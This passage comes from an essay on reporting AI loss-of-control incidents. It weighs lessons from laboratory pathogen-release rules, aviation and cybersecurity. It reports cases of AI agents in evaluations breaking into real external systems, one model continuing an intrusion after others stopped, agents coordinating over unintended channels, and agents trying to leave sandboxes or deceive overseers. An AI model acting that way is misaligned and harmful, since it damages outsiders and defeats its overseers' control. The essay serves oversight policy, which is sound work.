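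Reporting a breach can also protect other companies. Bouke's audit includes three incidents in tests run by the same outside evaluator, Irregular. They involved a Claude model in April 2026, Google's Gemini in May and a Meta model in July. In all three, the test environment had an open route to the internet and the intended target matched a real system. A warning in April might have prevented the other two. But the disclosures came only in July and August, and Anthropic found its cases by searching old transcripts. A duty to report would have helped only if somebody had noticed the first breach much sooner.

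For the most serious AI failures, useful notice may have to come well before the event, because a report filed after control was permanently lost would be of little use. Gruetzemacher finds that very little work addresses what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. Gruetzemacher calls for response plans where regaining control would be extremely costly, and for investment in prevention where it would be impossible. Reports of earlier, harmless breaches could guide that investment if their causes are related to those of the serious failures.

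Early notice helps in both fields. In a laboratory, it often saves the person already exposed, while with AI it is more likely to protect people or companies not yet affected.

### 5. Breaches are separate events

Most laboratory accidents are largely independent of each other. If a researcher in Texas drops a flask, a researcher in Boston is no more likely to drop one. Some accidents do share a cause, such as a bad batch of gloves. Breaches by copies of one AI model are much less independent, because the copies share the same training and often the same tendencies.

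Suppose that each of *N* copies has a chance *F* of crossing a limit. If they behave independently, the chance that at least one crosses it is

1 − (1 − *F*)ᴺ.

If 100 copies of an AI system each have an independent 1% chance of crossing a limit, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. If the copies are so alike that either all of them cross it or none does, the chance of any breach falls to 1%, but a breach would involve all 100 copies. The average number of crossings is one in both cases. A long record without breaches is therefore less reassuring when the copies are alike, and a single breach is more alarming.

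Agents can also influence each other directly. Seven of Bouke's 22 incidents involved several agents, and in all seven the agents communicated through an unintended channel. Laboratory accidents don't work this way, because one spilled culture can't pass a method of escape to another.

Real copies fall somewhere between the two extremes, partly because their circumstances differ. In the OpenAI evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board came from those 198. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

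(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

The agents' tendencies mattered, but so did giving them tasks they couldn't complete. Models can also respond differently to similar mistakes. Gemini stopped all three of its intrusions during Irregular's tests once it recognised that the target was real, while Claude Opus 4.7 continued its own.

Copies of an AI model are less independent of one another than separate laboratories are, which strengthens the case for reporting. One breach may reveal how thousands of other copies would behave in the same circumstances, and the developer may be able to correct them all. But officials can't treat a hundred reports about one model as a hundred independent pieces of evidence. They would need to group reports by model, task and cause.

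### 6. Officials can handle the number of reports

The select agent program received 273 release reports in 2024, few enough for its staff to read each one. AI agents could lead to far more reports. If people started ten million agent sessions a day and one in 100,000 involved a breach, there would be 100 breaches a day, or 36,500 a year, more than 130 times the number of laboratory reports. Reports of blocked attempts could add many more.

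Nobody knows how many AI control failures have happened. The Loss of Control Observatory, which collects complaints from the social network X, counted more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to AInauten's *Immer mehr Vorfälle, in denen AI der Kontrolle entgleitet*. This count is a poor measure of how often breaches happen, because it depends on how many people use agents and how many complain on X. It is still a good reason to doubt that Bouke's 22 well-documented incidents are close to the total.

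Sidhu and colleagues describe how large numbers of alerts already burden reviewers inside AI companies, who have to separate false alarms from real incidents. A government office with a small staff would do worse if it received every alert, and could easily overlook the few in which an agent had reached a real person.

On the other hand, computers can do much of the sorting. AI companies already use quick filters on live activity, slower analysis of whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. Compulsory reporting has also worked for automated driving. Dixon and Frase report that US road safety officials investigated 42 crashes probably involving driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. After a 2021 order made reporting compulsory, officials recorded 522 crashes involving various levels of automated driving in less than two years. More such cars were probably on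 the road by then, but the order must explain much of the increase.

A rule that required a full report of every breach and blocked attempt would probably fail, but a rule could work if it required individual reports only when an agent reached an outsider or deceived its overseers, and totals for the rest. If developers also stated how many sessions the totals covered, officials could calculate a rate, which they can't do from the published laboratory figures.

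### 7. Outsiders can check

The government licenses laboratories that hold select agents and can inspect them unannounced. By contrast, assurances about AI safety still depend heavily on what developers choose to disclose, according to a July 2026 finding by the United Nations panel reported in eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. The panel also found that most countries lack the technical capacity to do their own evaluations of the leading models.

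*Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* observes that researchers generally agree with precautions against pathogens because the precautions protect them. This self-interest reduces the need for inspection in laboratories. An engineer whose AI agent breaks into another company's server is in no physical danger. The people at risk are usually outsiders, who have no say in the developer's precautions, so voluntary good practice is likely to be less reliable in AI development than in laboratories.

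Laboratories, like AI companies, report mainly on themselves, and inspectors at Texas A&M missed a recent exposure, so the contrast between the two is easy to overstate. The outside assessors now working with Anthropic and OpenAI could also find some breaches. They may be able to rerun the same model in a simulation, whereas nobody can repeat a spill exactly.

Hiring is a harder problem to solve. Anderson-Samways and Acharya judged that most federal laboratory inspectors had adequate expertise, but doubted that a government could recruit AI specialists as easily, because private companies pay so much more. Smaller countries would find it even harder.

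Someone also has to check how governments run their reporting systems. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses whether countries' systems explicitly cover near misses and whether officials have published records of specific incidents they received or handled. The second criterion is useful because a country could pass a good law and never act on a report.

AI currently falls furthest short of laboratories on this condition. Unlike the problem of a model's changing abilities, this shortfall is mostly a matter of law and money. Governments could choose to require licences and inspections for AI developers.

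### Would aviation or cybersecurity be a better model?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) points to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, where people learned to manage dangerous systems through incident reports, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards. Qinghua Lu, a panel member, warned that these practices "may not be enough" as agents become harder to monitor. According to the panel's brief, pooling reports is useful because no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. The brief presents other industries' practices as options without recommending one.

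Aviation is the better model for near misses. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can report unsafe events and hazardous situations to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, even if no harm resulted. NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots, runs the system and removes names from the reports. An AI engineer who noticed that agents kept trying to leave a sandbox could report the attempts to a similar system without deciding whether they met a legal definition.

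Aviation's confidential reports depend on a person who was there and has a reason to speak up. A pilot knows when two aircraft nearly collided, but an AI agent may have broken into a server while everyone responsible for it was asleep. Voluntary reports also can't measure how common a problem is. Dixon and Frase found that only 103 providers had registered with a national programme for sharing patient safety reports, in a country with 6,129 hospitals.

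Aviation's other useful practice is independent investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates significant accidents using flight recorders, and an AI agent's log could serve the same purpose if the agent couldn't alter it. The board can't force anyone to follow its recommendations, so it works alongside regulators that can, and an AI board would need to work with a similar regulator.

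Cybersecurity reporting is the best fit when an AI agent enters somebody else's computers, because its rules are designed for possibly hidden intruders, damage that can spread fast and incomplete early information. A 2022 US law directed the government's cybersecurity agency to require critical infrastructure companies to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Federal agencies must report their own incidents within one hour, and Dixon and Frase note that the guidelines moved the search for a root cause to the end of the process so that it wouldn't delay the warning. These deadlines suit AI better than the week laboratories have to file Form 3 or the 15 days California allows.

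Cybersecurity also has a definition that doesn't depend on damage. A US presidential directive counts an event as a cyber incident if it "actually or imminently jeopardizes" a computer system or its information. But cybersecurity reporting is a weaker precedent in one respect, because it usually treats the company as the victim of somebody else's attack. In an AI control failure, the intruder may be the company's own AI model. Changing the passwords protects the server, but the AI model keeps the tendency that led it to break in. An AI agent might also deceive its overseers while using only the computers it was allowed to use, and a rule about intrusions could miss that.

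The laboratory rule requires a report before anyone can tell whether harm will follow. Neither aviation nor cybersecurity reporting replaces it, because aviation's confidential reports are voluntary and the 2022 cybersecurity law covers only substantial incidents. But aviation handles near misses and investigations better, and cybersecurity has better deadlines.

### Which laboratory practices transfer

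| Laboratory practice | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a breach that harmed nobody | Yes | Officials can apply it without predicting every kind of damage |
| Reporting material that nobody can account for | Yes, for passwords, model copies and logs | A developer may know that something is missing long before it knows what happened |
| Giving notice first and explaining later | Yes, with shorter deadlines | Finding the cause takes time, but software acts within seconds |
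| Using physical barriers as the limit | With changes | An agent's scope needs a written record, made in advance, that the agent can't alter |
| Following up exposed people | With changes | Developers should warn affected outsiders, undo what they can and replace exposed passwords |
| Filing a separate report for each event | With changes | Copies share causes and may produce too many events, so some reports should cover groups or rates |
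| Licensing and inspecting laboratories | With changes | Inspectors would need access to models and logs, and governments would need to recruit specialists |
| Confidential reporting of near misses | With changes | Aviation offers a tested design, but a few large developers are hard to anonymise |
| Excusing a leak that a second barrier caught | No | The failed barrier may be the only early sign that an agent can get through |
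| Regulating from a list of dangerous agents | No | A model's abilities change with each version, and some appear only after release |
| Counting on an incubation period | No | An agent's action can take full effect before anyone reads an alert |
| Relying on workers' wish to protect themselves | No | The people in danger are usually outside the company |
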